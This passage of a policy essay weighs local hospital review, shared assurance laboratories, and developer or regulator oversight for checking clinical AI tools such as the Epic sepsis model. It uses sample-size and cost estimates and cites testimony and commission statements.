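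This example is weaker evidence for local review than it seems, because much of the shortfall probably came from how Epic had defined sepsis. A single competent reviewer anywhere in the country could have spotted that in the documentation and warned hundreds of hospitals. A later study provides better evidence for local review. The same model's AUC varied widely across four health systems, so no central reviewer could have given one figure that was right for all of them.

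Some facts are also available only locally. A national body can't know that a vascular clinic has 100 free appointments, that a department has no interpreters at night, or that the people who proposed a project promised to help patients who are not white men.

The argument for shared assurance laboratories is that small hospitals may not be able to afford to test models themselves. In these laboratories, specialists test a model on data from many places and publish the results for any hospital to use. Stanford's Nigam Shah and co-authors, including officials from the FDA and HHS, proposed a national network of them in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2024.

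Besides helping with money, these laboratories would solve a shortage of cases that a larger budget wouldn't fix. Suppose a 25-bed hospital treats 40 people with sepsis a year, four of whom belong to a particular ethnic group. If a model's sensitivity for that group is about 0.8, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes 62 cases, which the hospital would need more than 15 years to collect. A laboratory that pooled records from 50 such hospitals would have 200 cases from the group in a year.

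Pooling would also save work. Stanford's audit of two mortality models took about 115 person-hours per setting. If 100 hospitals each spent that long on the same tool, they would use 11,500 hours. If a laboratory instead spent 1,000 hours on a thorough test, and each hospital spent ten hours checking how the results apply to its own patients, the total would be 2,000 hours. The laboratory's figure is a guess, and hard evidence on what these laboratories cost is scarce, but the shared approach would still take fewer hours if the true figure were several times higher.

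Laboratories also have weaknesses. Large, well-funded hospitals are best able to supply the data they need, so the pooled patients may not resemble those of the small hospitals the laboratories are meant to help. If developers pay for the tests, a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. A hospital might also treat a certificate as a reason not to check how a model performs on its own patients. A certificate that recommended one threshold for the sepsis model would have been wrong for at least one of the two hospital systems, Michigan or Emory.

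One argument for having developers and regulators take the lead is that hospitals usually can't fix the problems they find. The developer has the training data and can change the label or retrain the model, and one correction then reaches every customer. The cost algorithm's bias shrank greatly when its maker tried a different label. A hospital that had found the same problem could only have stopped using the tool or built another. Regulators can also compel a company to release results that a small customer has no power to demand.

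In March 2026, members of the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed accreditation and new routes to deployment. They said the proposals should not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to show that their systems are safe, perform well and improve patients' outcomes (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026)). But the Commission accepts in its summary of its call for evidence that governance, oversight or training might deal with some problems better than national regulation.

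Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost algorithm, called for more available health data, regulation focused on what matters, and a market for high-value health AI, a position that doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute (*Obermeyer Written Testimony*, 2025, submitted to a committee of the US House of Representatives). Better access to data would help all three kinds of reviewer, since an outside researcher could test a model without waiting for its maker or a hospital to test it. Obermeyer discloses having co-founded a company and a non-profit that create such data resources, so the proposal would probably benefit both.

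Relying on regulators currently leaves gaps. Few FDA-cleared devices have public results by race or ethnicity, and many tools fall outside device law. Better rules could fix both problems. An approved eye tool also did badly with the camera and patients in Punjab, and fixing that kind of problem would require testing at the site.

The three positions conflict less if each task goes to whoever has the information for it. The developer can explain the label and the training data. A laboratory can measure accuracy in groups that are too small for any one hospital to study. The hospital can count the patients the tool would flag and check whether they fit its stated goal, ask staff and patients what should happen next, and confirm that appointments exist. Even a small hospital could do the count with a database query and no statistician, provided that its records supplier lets it see the flags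 before go-live.

Public funding seems the most natural way to pay for the shared part, because the hospitals that most need a laboratory are the least able to pay a subscription, and developers' fees create a conflict of interest. In the UK, Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said in response to the Commission's report that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI at the scale needed.
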